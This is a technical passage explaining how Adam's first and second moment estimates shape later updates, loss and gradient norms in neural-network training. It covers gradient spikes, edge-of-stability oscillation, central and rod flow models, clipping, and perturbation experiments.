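With β2 = 0.999, the updates peak at 5.2 times their normal size after 17 steps. By then m has covered most of the distance to its new level, while √v has only risen from 1 to 1.6 on its way to 10. In a log, the gradient norm would jump once and stay flat, while the update size would climb for 17 steps and then take thousands more to return to normal. A larger sustained jump would raise the peak only a little, to at most about 6.6 times the normal size.

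With β2 = 0.95, the updates first get smaller. Squaring gives a large gradient extra weight, so the first large gradient multiplies √v by 2.4 but m by only 1.9. After that, m grows faster than √v, and the updates pass their normal size after about seven steps, peak at 1.11 times that size and then settle back to it.

Tied memories produce the deepest dip, to 0.58, even though the lag term is zero. The dip comes from the remainder, which is large after an abrupt change. Tying the memories therefore removes the response to slow drift but not to a jump. It also guarantees that updates never exceed their normal size here, since m² cannot exceed v.

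A tenfold fall in gradient size affects updates for longer than a tenfold rise, because the old, large squared gradients dominate v until they have almost completely decayed. With β2 = 0.999, updates shrink to about a tenth of their normal size within 70 steps, are still at 0.16 of it after 1,000, and return to half only after about 3,500. With β2 = 0.95, they reach a low of 0.29 after about 32 steps and are back to 0.79 after 100.

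The effect reverses if m has a longer memory than v. In *Remark #2*, the blogger nor points out that stale momentum can then enlarge the steps when gradients shrink, and gives this as a reason to keep β1 below β2. With β1 = 0.99 and β2 = 0.9, a tenfold fall in gradient size would raise the updates to about 5.5 times their normal size after about 60 steps.

Ellis and colleagues compared their formula with actual training by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. PPO collects a batch of experience, trains on it for several passes and then collects a new one, so the objective changes abruptly and often. In the game environment Craftax-Classic, the gradient norm rose by about 29% after each change. With the default decay rates, the formula predicts that a lasting rise of that size makes updates up to 27% larger. The measured update norm did overshoot at first, but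 then fell much faster than the formula predicts, because the gradient norm soon dropped below its starting level. This supports the formula for the early part of the response, but shows that assuming a lasting rise is a simplification, even where abrupt changes are routine.

### When the gradient is mostly noise

A consistent sign is the exception in mini-batch training, so the same change needs a second calculation for pure noise. Suppose every gradient has the same size but a random sign, and that size then becomes k times larger. The typical first moment comes from the average of m², in which old contributions shrink by β1² per step, or 0.81 for β1 = 0.9. Relative to its normal level of 0.23, the update size after n steps is

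√{[β1²ⁿ + k²(1 − β1²ⁿ)] / [β2ⁿ + k²(1 − β2ⁿ)]}

This is exact for gradients of fixed size. If their size also varied randomly, the peaks would be somewhat lower, because m and v would tend to be large at the same time.

After a tenfold rise at β2 = 0.999, updates peak at 6.8 times normal after seven steps, which is higher and earlier than with a consistent sign. In absolute terms the peak is lower, at about 1.55, because the normal level is only 0.23. At β2 = 0.95, there is no initial dip, and updates jump to 1.82 times normal on the first step, then decline to 1.24 times after 20 steps. Even when β1 = β2, updates now overshoot, reaching 1.35 times normal.

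Noise removes the dip because it makes the update smaller before the large gradient arrives. Zhou and colleagues calculate that when one gradient is so large that everything else in m and v becomes negligible, the size of the normalized update on that step approaches (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2), the ratio in Kingma and Ba's bound. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, this is 0.45. Such a gradient therefore lowers the update size for a parameter with perfectly consistent gradients, which is normally 1, and raises it for a parameter with pure noise, which is normally 0.23. By the steady formula, the update size is already 0.45 when the mean gradient is about 0.43 times the noise, so a huge gradient leaves it unchanged. The update sizes of 0.2 to 0.3 that Su observed in language-model runs are on the noisier side of this point.

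### A spike that lasts one step

Most changes in a logged gradient norm are brief. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined the first 1,000 steps of training for language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They counted a gradient as a spike if it was more than 50 times its average size, and found such spikes in every model, across many layers and on two text datasets. The largest spikes were about 1,000 times the typical gradient.

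They also simulated how a single gradient spike affects Adam's moving averages. Ordinary gradients had a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, and the spike had a size of 10. The first moment, m, took about 50 steps to recover, while the second moment, v, was still elevated after more than 200. The spike's contribution to m therefore adds to the updates for a few dozen steps, while its contribution to v shrinks them until it decays.

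The table combines the two effects for a spike ten times the normal gradient size, with β1 = 0.9. The figures are again illustrative calculations, given as multiples of the normal update size. In the noise columns, the gradients have a fixed size and random signs.

| Steps after the spike | Consistent sign, β2 = 0.999 | Consistent sign, β2 = 0.95 | Noise, β2 = 0.999 | Noise, β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
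| 0 | 1.81 | 0.78 | 4.25 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 1.73 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

For a noisy parameter at β2 = 0.95, the spike raises the update size to 1.8 times normal. The excess is gone after nine steps, and after 20 steps the updates have fallen to 0.68 times normal. If the gradient has a consistent sign, the updates at the same β2 are below normal from the beginning. At β2 = 0.999, the updates for both kinds of parameter stay above normal for 25 to 28 steps, then drop to about 4% below it and take on the order of a thousand steps to recover.

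The lagged correlation between gradient norm and update size can therefore be positive or negative even when Adam works the same way. At a lag of 20 steps, these spikes would raise the correlation with β2 = 0.999 and lower it with β2 = 0.95. At a lag of five steps with β2 = 0.95, they would raise it for noisy parameters and lower it for consistent ones. The same spike can produce a positive correlation at a short lag and a negative one at a longer lag. A log with an entry only every ten steps may miss the rise in update size at β2 = 0.95 and record only the fall.

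At β2 = 0.999, updates are still well above normal 100 steps after a lasting tenfold rise in gradient size, but below normal 100 steps after a one-step spike. The measured correlation will therefore depend on the mix of brief and lasting changes in a run.

These examples assume that β2 is larger than β1², as it usually is, and that gradients are not clipped. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026) shows that when β2 is smaller than β1², a spike fades from the denominator faster than from the numerator, and what remains in m can produce a late update that grows with the size of the spike. With the usual settings, the spike fades from the numerator faster, and the update stays bounded. Clipping would shrink the spike before it reaches Adam. If only some parameters spike, it would also shrink the gradients of all the others on that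 step.

### Rare large gradients that stay in the denominator

If spikes recur before the last one has decayed out of v, the updates between them stay smaller than normal. Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, works out how strong this suppression can be, using noise designed to make it severe. Let M2 be the memory length of v and σ the standard deviation of the noise. At each step, the noise takes a large negative value of about −σ√M2 with probability 1/M2, and otherwise a small positive value of about σ/√M2, which keeps the average at zero.

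With β2 = 0.999 and σ = 1, the noise is −31.6 about once in 1,000 steps and +0.032 the rest of the time. The square of a large value is about 1,000 and enters v with a weight of 0.001, so it adds about 1 to v. That contribution lasts roughly 1,000 steps, which is also the average wait for the next large value, so √v stays near 1 even though almost every gradient is tiny. If the true slope is also 0.032, the gradient on a step without a large value is 0.063 and the update is roughly 0.06. Without the large value's square in v, that update would be 1.

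In general, the ordinary gradients shrink in proportion to 1/√M2 while the denominator stays about the same size. Kim proves that if the true slope is at most σ/√M2, the average positive part of the normalized update is at most of order M2^(−1/2) once the effect of the start of the run has faded. Positive is the direction of progress here, since the true slope is positive and the large noise values are negative.

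The proof sorts the possible histories by the age of the most recent large gradient:

- The chance that this gradient is s steps old is (1 − β2) · β2ˢ.
- Its square alone keeps √v above a constant times σ · β2^(s/2), because nothing else in v can be negative and cancel it.
- No gradient in m is larger than the small positive value plus the true slope, so the positive part of m cannot exceed that sum either.

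Dividing the limit on m by the limit on √v gives the largest possible positive update at each age. This limit rises as the large gradient fades from v, but on a logarithmic scale the probability of reaching that age falls twice as fast as the limit rises. The average over all ages therefore remains of order M2^(−1/2). This leaves only histories with no large gradient so far, and their probability, β2ᵗ, shrinks toward zero.

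The argument establishes the scaling better than the size. With β1 = 0, Kim's bound is 12/√M2 plus the fading initial term. For β2 = 0.999, the first term is 0.38, several times the direct estimate of 0.06. The same scaling holds with bias correction and when β1 is tied to β2. Tying them removes the magnitude lag, but an old squared gradient still shrinks later updates if the shared memory is long.

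Kim's noise changes with M2, so we can't use the result to predict what happens when someone changes β2 on a fixed dataset. To see that effect, we can keep the noise from the example, with one value of −31.6 per 1,000 steps, and lower β2 to 0.95. Each large gradient now adds about 50 to v instead of 1, which suppresses the next updates more strongly but for a much shorter time. After about 180 steps, its share of v is smaller than that of the ordinary gradients, which leaves an average of about 800 steps of nearly normal updates before the next large gradient.

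To show that this can slow optimization, Kim adds the noise to a one-dimensional problem with a long, constant slope that ends in a flat minimum. With β1 = 0 and sufficiently small steps, Adam has at least an even chance of staying on the slope for the whole run, so the average gradient remains at least of order M2^(−1/2). Replacing √v with the size of the current gradient removes the dependence on past gradients, and the average gradient falls to order 1/M2. In *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients*, Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) construct a separate example in which v depends on gradients from the entire run, and a single rare spike keeps the parameter on a slope for a constant fraction of training.

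Both constructions are worst cases with β1 = 0, and they don't show how often real gradients behave this way. The spikes Huang and colleagues recorded are large enough for their squares to matter once stored in the second-moment estimate, but the effect also depends on how often spikes recur in the same parameter's gradient.

A log of update size could easily fail to show this suppression, because the root mean square gives most weight to large updates. With β1 = 0.9, a parameter that has just received one of Kim's large gradients gets much larger updates than usual for about ten steps. If many such parameters spike at different times, the few that spiked recently would dominate the logged value at each step while nearly all the others barely moved.

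## How the memory acts on later loss and later gradients

Adam's averages set the length and direction of each step, but what the step does to the loss also depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along the way. For a small change Δ in the parameters θ, the second-order expansion of the loss is

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ g·Δ + ½ · ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Adam's step is Δ = −ηu, with u the normalized update, so

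change in loss ≈ −η · (g·u) + ½η² · uᵀHu

The term with g is the drop in loss if the slope stayed the same throughout the step. The term with H is the loss that curvature adds. Doubling the step doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so along a direction that curves upward, a long enough step always raises the loss.

Both averages affect the loss through u. If the gradient has just reversed and m still points along the older gradients, g·u is negative and the step raises the loss even where there is no curvature. The second moment scales the step, which changes the balance between the first-order decrease in loss and the increase from curvature.

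### One gradient, four different pasts

In this example, a single parameter θ has loss 50θ², so the curvature is 100 everywhere. At θ = 0.01, the loss is 0.005 and the gradient is 1. The learning rate is 0.01 and β2 is 0.95. β1 is 0, so m is the current gradient and Adam is essentially RMSProp. The table shows the next step for four values of v, all of which already include the current gradient.

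| Size of past gradients | v | Step | Gain | Curvature cost | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00125 | −0.00375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.03125 | +0.00625 |

The parameter, the loss and the gradient are the same in every row. If earlier gradients had size 1, the step lands exactly on the minimum. If they were about a third as large, the step overshoots and the loss more than doubles.

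In this example the loss rises when η times the curvature, divided by √v, exceeds 2. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, derive an exact version for any number of parameters and any twice-differentiable loss, again without momentum. Leaving out ε, it is

change in loss = ½η · (W − 2) · Σ g²/√v

where the sum runs over the parameters. W is η times the curvature along the step, measured after rescaling each parameter by √v and averaged over the path of the step. In the four rows of the table, W is 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5.

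### Preconditioned sharpness

W describes only the direction in which the optimizer is moving. Preconditioned sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction after the same rescaling. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of H with each row divided by the corresponding parameter's √v + ε. It determines whether a small oscillation will grow.

In the one-parameter example, each step multiplies θ by 1 − 100η/√v. If 100η/√v is between 1 and 2, the parameter crosses the minimum but lands closer to it. At exactly 2, it lands equally far on the other side, and above 2 it lands farther away with each step. Without momentum, the threshold for preconditioned sharpness is therefore 2/η.

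Momentum raises the threshold from 2/η to (2/η) · (1 + β1)/(1 − β1), which is 38/η for β1 = 0.9. A gradient that reverses at every step mostly cancels in the first moment m, leaving a nineteenth of its size, so the curvature can be 19 times higher before the oscillation grows. Both thresholds depend on treating v as constant over a few steps, which is reasonable when β2 is close to 1.

In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked the figure of 38 on a one-parameter loss with a curvature of 1. As the gradients shrank, v shrank with them, so η/√v rose. At every learning rate they tried, the loss jumped when that ratio reached about 38.

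With more parameters, crossing the threshold does not raise the loss at once, because the gradient may have only a small component in the unstable direction. In a small two-layer network that Bai and colleagues trained with Adam, preconditioned sharpness exceeded the threshold at 10 steps, but the loss spiked only seven times. Each spike came when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the threshold.

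### How oscillation raises v and v damps oscillation

Neural networks trained on the full dataset tend to move up to this threshold and stay near it, a regime called the edge of stability. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) documented it for Adam. The second moment helps to hold training there:

- When preconditioned sharpness is above the threshold, steps along the sharpest direction overshoot by more each time, and the gradient norm rises.
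- The gradients alternate in sign, but their squares do not, so v rises.
- A larger v shortens the steps and lowers the preconditioned sharpness. Below the threshold, the oscillation subsides.
- The gradients are now small, so v decays and preconditioned sharpness rises again.

The next table continues the last row of the earlier example, in which v began at 0.16. Its values are calculated for one parameter without noise.

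| Step | Gradient size | v | η × curvature / √v | Loss before the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.160 | 2.50 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.265 | 1.94 | 0.0113 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.381 | 1.62 | 0.0047 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.337 | 1.72 | 0.0001 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 0.249 | 2.00 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 2.33 | 0.0001 |
| 24 | 0.44 | 0.168 | 2.44 | 0.0010 |
| 27 | 1.03 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 0.0053 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.323 | 1.76 | 0.0024 |

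The gradient peaks at steps 2 and 27, and v peaks two or three steps later each time. The large gradient at step 2 is followed by a very small loss 12 steps later and a large loss 25 steps later, although the curvature never changes. v takes longer to respond when the gradient starts to grow again. It keeps falling for nine more steps, until step 23, because v can rise only when the squared gradient is larger than v.

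The cycles gradually shrink toward a balanced state in which θ alternates between +0.005 and −0.005, the gradient's size is 0.5 and v stays at 0.25. Near that state, one cycle takes about 20 steps with β2 = 0.95 and about 140 with β2 = 0.999. The memory length of v therefore affects how quickly gradient norm and loss rise and fall, even after the average loss has stopped changing.

In a real network, oscillation also lowers the curvature itself. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain this with one more term in the expansion. Suppose the weights are a distance x from their average position, along a direction with curvature S. The gradient there is roughly

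gradient at the average position + xS · (sharp direction) + ½x² · (gradient of S)

The middle term changes sign with x, so it cancels over two steps. The last term contains x², so it keeps the same sign when x changes sign, and every step moves the weights slightly toward lower curvature. Plain gradient descent has this correction too, but it has no v to shorten its steps.

### Evidence for the loop

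Fong and Yang prove that the loop corrects deviations both above and below the threshold on a quadratic loss that curves along only one direction. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the rescaled curvature cannot stay below about 1.99, on a scale where the threshold is 2. It also cannot stay above the threshold, except for certain combinations of position and momentum where the oscillation shrinks even though the frozen-v analysis predicts instability. The proofs for general losses leave out momentum.

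Their experiments, which go beyond the proofs, covered fully connected networks, image classifiers, recurrent networks and GPT-2 medium. The curvature along the gradient stayed near 2 whenever training was at the edge of stability. Preconditioned sharpness was sometimes far above its threshold, especially without momentum, because the gradient may have almost no component in the sharpest directions. High preconditioned sharpness alone is therefore weak evidence that the loss is about to rise.

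Consecutive gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions for long stretches while the loss kept falling smoothly. When Fong and Yang evaluated the loss halfway between consecutive positions, the curve was smoother and usually lower. Most of the movement was back and forth, and a much smaller drift reduced the loss. The GPT-2 runs used the same 64 sequences at every step, so they show the effect in a large network but not in ordinary language-model training.

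The gradient norm in such a run mostly measures the oscillation. Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer by gradient descent and found that the squared gradient norm was much larger at the actual weights than at their average position. The gradient norm can therefore rise while training progresses steadily.

### The average path of RMSProp

The individual oscillations are hard to predict, so Cohen and colleagues model the average path through them with a differential equation they call a central flow. It covers RMSProp with full-batch training, which uses the entire dataset at every step, but not Adam with momentum.

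They write the weights as an average position plus an oscillation whose own average is zero. Averaging the gradient then leaves the gradient at the average position plus the push toward lower curvature. The average squared gradient, which v follows, becomes for each parameter

average of g² ≈ ḡ² + (4v/η²) · q

where ḡ is the gradient at the average position and q is the variance of that parameter's oscillation. The oscillation adds to v even though it cancels out of the average gradient.

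Cohen and colleagues determine the size of the oscillation from three conditions: preconditioned sharpness must not rise above the threshold, only directions exactly at the threshold may oscillate, and no variance may be negative. Only one pattern of oscillation satisfies all three. In the one-parameter example, ḡ is zero at the minimum and q must equal η²/4, which gives the same swing of 0.005 to either side.

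The team tested the flows on six kinds of network, including a ResNet, a vision transformer, a sequence transformer and a Mamba model, using a subset of the CIFAR-10 images and an artificial sorting task. The flows closely predicted the smoothed loss curve, the variance of the oscillations, the average squared gradients and v. The distance between the predicted and actual weights generally stayed small, and was much smaller than for a model that leaves out the oscillations.

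The flows were less accurate at high learning rates, after very large spikes and in networks with non-smooth parts such as ReLU activations. They were also often less accurate for cross-entropy, the usual language-model loss, than for squared error. The derivation is informal, so the support for it comes from these tests, and computing the flows is feasible only for small networks.

The curvature reduction caused by oscillation can slow progress at first and speed it up later. Cohen and colleagues ran a version of the RMSProp central flow without the push toward lower curvature. It moved into sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and its loss fell more slowly in the long run. In a simplified RMSProp with one step size for the whole network, stronger curvature reduction made the loss fall more slowly at first but led to larger steps and faster progress later. A correlation between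 oscillation and loss over a few steps may therefore have the opposite sign from one over thousands.

### When the current weights determine v

For any given weights, the central flow has exactly one value of v at which v stops changing. Cohen and colleagues show that it solves an optimization problem, which for RMSProp amounts to minimizing

Σ (√v + ḡ²/√v)

while keeping preconditioned sharpness at or below 2/η. Without the constraint, √v would equal the size of ḡ. The constraint raises v where the steps would otherwise be unstable. With one parameter, √v is the larger of |ḡ| and η times the curvature divided by two.

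This stationary value does not include past gradients. In a ResNet trained with β2 = 0.99, v approached it some time after training reached the edge of stability and then followed it as the weights changed. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in other networks, with faster convergence for smaller β2, but they cannot explain why v tracks it so closely at 0.99.

They also built a simpler flow that ignores the history of v and sets v to its stationary value. It accurately predicted how fast the loss was falling at various points in training. Over moderate stretches, it also predicted the path of the weights fairly well, though not as well as the full flow. In those runs, the history of v had some effect on the path but added little to predictions of how fast the loss was falling.

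If v follows its stationary value, the learning rate η can have little direct effect on η/√v, the factor that multiplies each gradient. Where curvature sets √v, doubling η doubles the oscillating gradients and quadruples v, so η/√v does not change. A log would show a higher gradient norm, although the optimizer still multiplies each gradient by the same factor.

### Adding momentum with rod flow

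*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to Adam. Rod flow represents two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod. The midpoint follows the slow movement of the weights, and the rod's length and direction describe the oscillation.

With momentum, the first moment m reverses along with the weights, so each end of the rod needs its own position and first moment. The second moment can remain a single smooth quantity because squaring removes the gradient's sign. It moves toward the average of the squared gradients at the two ends.

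Regis and Chewi tested rod flow on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each trained on the same 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with β2 = 0.999. Rod flow followed the middle of Adam's path several orders of magnitude more closely than a model without oscillation, and preconditioned sharpness settled at the predicted threshold. But the runs used β1 values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, all below the usual 0.9, and rod flow became less accurate as β1 increased. One possible reason is that at higher β1 the weights may repeat every four steps instead of every two, which a rod with two ends cannot represent. Like the central flows, rod flow applies only to full-batch training.

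The original rod flow also had to start after the oscillation was established. In a November follow-up, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) trace this to the rod's length, which mixed the oscillation with ordinary downhill movement. The two are similar in size when training first reaches the edge. The corrected version includes only the alternating part, so it can follow the transition. It also needs a small minimum oscillation, because rounding errors keep the real oscillation from disappearing before training reaches the edge.

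The follow-up also derives central flows for Adam and AdamW, and both kinds of flow tracked an AdamW run with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. Rod flow averages out only the reversal at every step and keeps the slower rise and fall of the oscillation, while central flow averages out both. The cycle of about 25 steps in the earlier table would therefore appear in rod flow but not in central flow. It could also appear in a log with an entry at every step.

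### When the past of v still matters

If v is close to its stationary value, two runs with the same weights but different past gradients will soon take nearly the same steps. Old gradient norms may still help forecast the loss from a log, but mainly because they contain information about the current weights and curvature, which the log omits. If v lags behind, old gradients also directly make the next steps longer or shorter than the current weights alone would, as in the magnitude lag. Perturbing v without changing the weights can distinguish the two cases.

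The effect of v's memory depends on how quickly v adapts compared with how quickly its stationary value changes. Halving √v takes at least two half-lives of v, which is 27 steps with β2 = 0.95 and about 1,390 with β2 = 0.999. Suppose the curvature in a sharp direction halves over 200 steps. √v can fall along with the curvature if β2 = 0.95, but with β2 = 0.999 it falls by less than 10% in that time, so the steps remain much shorter than the new curvature requires.

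Past gradients should therefore matter most when the memory is long, soon after training reaches the edge of stability, and after a spike or an abrupt change in the data or learning rate. They should matter least when training is slow and settled and β2 is small. The first moment always adds some history too, but only a short one when β1 = 0.9.

With mini-batches, sampling noise also contributes to v. If the mean gradient is a fifth of the noise, the noise supplies about 96% of v, and an oscillation has to add 21% to v to raise √v by 10%. The feedback through v is then probably weaker than in full-batch training. The noise level depends on the current weights and the batch size, so v could still follow a value set by current conditions, but the central-flow experiments do not test this. Cohen and colleagues caution that adaptive optimizers could behave quite differently with mini-batches.

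The feedback fails when v shrinks too far relative to the curvature and then recovers too slowly. Bai and colleagues show this on a one-parameter quadratic loss with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99. Preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold at step 782 and the gradients began to grow, but they were still so small that v kept decaying at almost the rate set by β2. v did not rise until step 845, after the loss had spiked. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, v responded at once and the run only oscillated. The same pattern appeared in a 10-million-parameter transformer trained on mini-batches of 2,048 sequences. Before each of seven spikes, the norm of v in the affected layers shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β2. Lowering β2 reduced spikes in this model and in a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens. The proof covers only one parameter without momentum,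 and Bai and colleagues expect changes in curvature to contribute to spikes in large models along with the slow response of v.

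## Which influences between the metrics are real

The loop between oscillation and v is one route from past gradients to later loss. Drawing the direct causes over two training steps makes it easier to check other supposed influences. In plain Adam, without clipping or a rule for skipping steps, they are:

- weights and batch at step t → loss and gradient at step t
- gradient at step t, together with the old m and v → new m and v
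- new m and v → update at step t
- weights and update at step t → weights at step t + 1
- weights and batch at step t + 1 → loss and gradient at step t + 1

An arrow means that changing the quantity on its left, with everything else fixed, can change the quantity on its right. The learning rate also affects every change in the weights, but it normally follows a schedule chosen before the run.

Only the weights and the two moments carry the effects of past batches forward. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the state of a run as these three. Given the batch and the optimizer settings, this state determines the next one.

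Under plain Adam, neither the logged loss nor the logged gradient norm affects the other metrics. The program differentiates the loss function but doesn't use its value, so adding 5 to the loss would raise every entry in the loss column and leave the run unchanged. Adam uses the individual entries of the gradient, not its norm, so a bug that doubled every gradient norm in the log wouldn't change the weights. The claim that the gradient norm affects later loss can therefore only be shorthand for an effect of the gradients themselves.

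Loss and gradient norm at the same step both depend on the weights and the batch. A batch of unusually difficult text can raise both without either affecting the other.

### The second moment as mediator and common cause

The second-moment estimate v mediates the effect of the gradient at step 100 on the loss at step 150. It is also a common cause of the update size at step 101 and the loss at step 150. Its value at step 101 affects that step's update and, because v changes slowly, the next 48 updates as well.

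Suppose two runs are on the same long slope, where one parameter's gradient stays at 1. Both runs have a learning rate of 0.01, a β2 of 0.999 and an m of 1. In run A, v is 1. In run B, v is 4 because its gradients were larger before it reached the slope. Over the next ten steps v hardly changes, so A takes steps of 0.01 and B takes steps of about 0.005. The loss falls by 0.10 in A and by about 0.05 in B.

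The run whose first update was twice as large also had its loss fall by 0.05 more. But doubling only B's first update, without changing its v, would lower B's loss by only a further 0.005. The other 0.045 of the gap comes from the nine later updates, which v also made smaller. Attributing the whole gap to the first update would therefore overestimate its effect tenfold. B's old gradients did cause the whole gap, through their effect on v.

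The first moment has the same two roles as v, but over a shorter time. The weights are also a common cause, because the curvature around them affects the gradients, the updates and the loss for many steps. Logging v in full would therefore remove only part of the problem.

### Clipping and step-skipping as real routes

Clipping makes the gradient norm influence the gradient that Adam receives. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time and stays at 1 while other parameters' gradients raise the norm to five times the clipping threshold for one step. Clipping then divides every gradient by five. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, this parameter's m falls from 1 to 0.92 and its v from 1 to 0.952, so its update shrinks by about 6%. Its unclipped gradient did not change, so the higher norm caused the smaller update.

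This influence exists only on steps where the gradient norm exceeds the clipping threshold, and runs differ widely in how often that happens. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which clipping acted on 0.16% of steady-state steps. Clipping was probably rare in Liu and colleagues' small-model runs too. The clipping threshold was 1, and for one of the three Adam-type optimizers they compared, the gradient norm after warmup averaged 0.313 and its 95th percentile was 0.417.

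Clipping can be more frequent early in training. *RMNP* (2026), a paper on another optimizer, plots how often the gradient norm exceeded the clipping threshold while GPT-2 models trained. The rate began to drop only after a delay that depended on model size, most visibly under AdamW. If clipping acts on every step, Adam always receives a gradient of the same norm, so the logged norm of the raw gradient could vary by a factor of ten without that variation affecting m or v.

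A fixed clipping threshold can also become unsuitable as training progresses. *ZClip* (2025) reports that gradient-norm spikes persisted in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a threshold of 1, and attributes this to a mismatch between the threshold and the norms at that stage of training. ZClip instead adapts the clipping to the run's own gradient norms. Past norms then affect how much the current gradient is clipped, so they can influence the current update without passing through m or v.

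Rules for skipping steps create a similar influence between the metrics, and some also use the loss. OLMo-core's six-standard-deviation rule for loss and gradient norm takes effect after 64 losses have been recorded. A value that triggers a skip stays in the record for the next 128 steps, which makes the rule less strict.

For example, suppose one loss is ten standard deviations above average and all the others vary normally. That loss raises the recorded standard deviation by about a third, so the limit rises from six of the original standard deviations to about eight. If a second spike then reaches seven of the original standard deviations, the optimizer takes a step it would otherwise have skipped. The old loss value therefore affects a later update, even though Adam never uses it.

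Optax, an optimization library for the JAX framework, offers a simpler rule with a fixed limit on the squared norm of the updates. Donaghy and colleagues' run also used a fixed limit and skipped a step if the norm before clipping was above 5, which happened for two batches. Rules like these have no effect on ordinary steps, so a correlation calculated over ordinary steps cannot measure their influence.

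A logged spike affects later training only if code or a person acts on it. The monitor in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor* compares loss and gradient norm with their recent averages, much like the skip rule, but only records how often they spike. A high loss can therefore change the update when the skip rule is on, but not when only the monitor is on. An engineer who sees a spike and restarts from an earlier checkpoint also makes the later weights depend on the logged loss.

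### What it means to raise the gradient norm

Even where the gradients matter, "raise the gradient norm" can describe many different interventions, because the norm combines millions of slopes. Total cholesterol similarly combines several kinds of cholesterol that relate differently to heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises. The gradient norm also leaves out how long a change lasts.

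The table shows four ways to double the size of one parameter's gradient, which was 1 at every earlier step. Each figure is the normalized update, calculated with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999.

| Change | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the loss from the beginning of the run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Double the loss from now on | 1.10 | 1.63 | 1.76 |
| Double the loss for one step | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
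| Change the gradient to −2 for one step | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The logged gradient norm at step 1 would be the same in all four cases. Doubling the loss for the whole run has no effect on the updates because the factor cancels. Doubling it partway through produces the long magnitude lag, while doubling it for one step produces only a brief rise in update size. Reversing the gradient and doubling its size for one step makes the updates smaller.

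Reducing the batch size is a more realistic way to raise the gradient norm, and it makes the updates smaller. An experiment on the gradient norm therefore has to specify which gradients change, in what direction and for how long.

### Small disturbances to the weights and the moments

Liu and colleagues intervened on m and v directly. They made two copies of a checkpoint and added random noise to only one component of one copy (the weights, m or v). They then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order, so any later difference between them came from the noise and its effects during training.

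Most of the experiments used a LLaMA-style language model with 76.8 million parameters, trained for 5,000 steps on the C4 text collection with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. The team tested ten checkpoints, from step 500 to step 5,000. At the middle noise level, 10⁻⁵, the noise vector was a hundred-thousandth as long as the vector it changed.

After 200 more steps, the team measured the separation between the two copies' updates, defined as the length of their difference divided by the length of the undisturbed update. Identical updates have a separation of zero, and two unrelated updates of equal length have a separation of about 1.41. At a noise level of 10⁻⁵, the average separation was 0.505 after noise in the weights, 0.507 after noise in m and 0.529 after noise in v.

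The moment estimates m and v therefore do influence the weights. At the start of the experiments on the moments, the two copies had identical weights and would have computed identical losses and gradients, so nobody could have told them apart from a log of loss and gradient norm at that point.

The three nearly equal averages do not mean that weights, m and v are equally influential, because the separation had largely stopped depending on the size of the initial disturbance. Even for v, increasing the noise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ barely changed the separation. Training amplifies small differences until they reach a plateau, and this amplification can be fast. In a pilot on a 1.485-billion-parameter model that used Muon for most weight matrices and AdamW for the rest, a weight difference of 10⁻⁶, by the team's relative measure, grew to between 0.024 and 0.072 in three steps.

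The distance between the two sets of weights depended on the amount of noise in v. At the checkpoints the team followed more closely, it rose from 0.113 to 0.171 to 0.818 as the noise increased tenfold each time, while noise in the weights or m made little difference. This is possibly because the noise is spread evenly across parameters, while v varies enormously between them. A parameter with gradients a hundredth of the typical size has a v ten thousand times smaller than typical, so noise of 10⁻⁴ relative to the typical v is as large as that parameter's entire v and can change its steps drastically.

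The copies differed far less in loss than in their updates. Held-out loss, measured on text outside the training set, differed by less than 0.06 between the copies, while the model's own loss fell from 5.48 to 3.92 over the run. For comparison, changing the order of the batches separated the updates by about 1.43 on average and produced loss differences of about 0.5.

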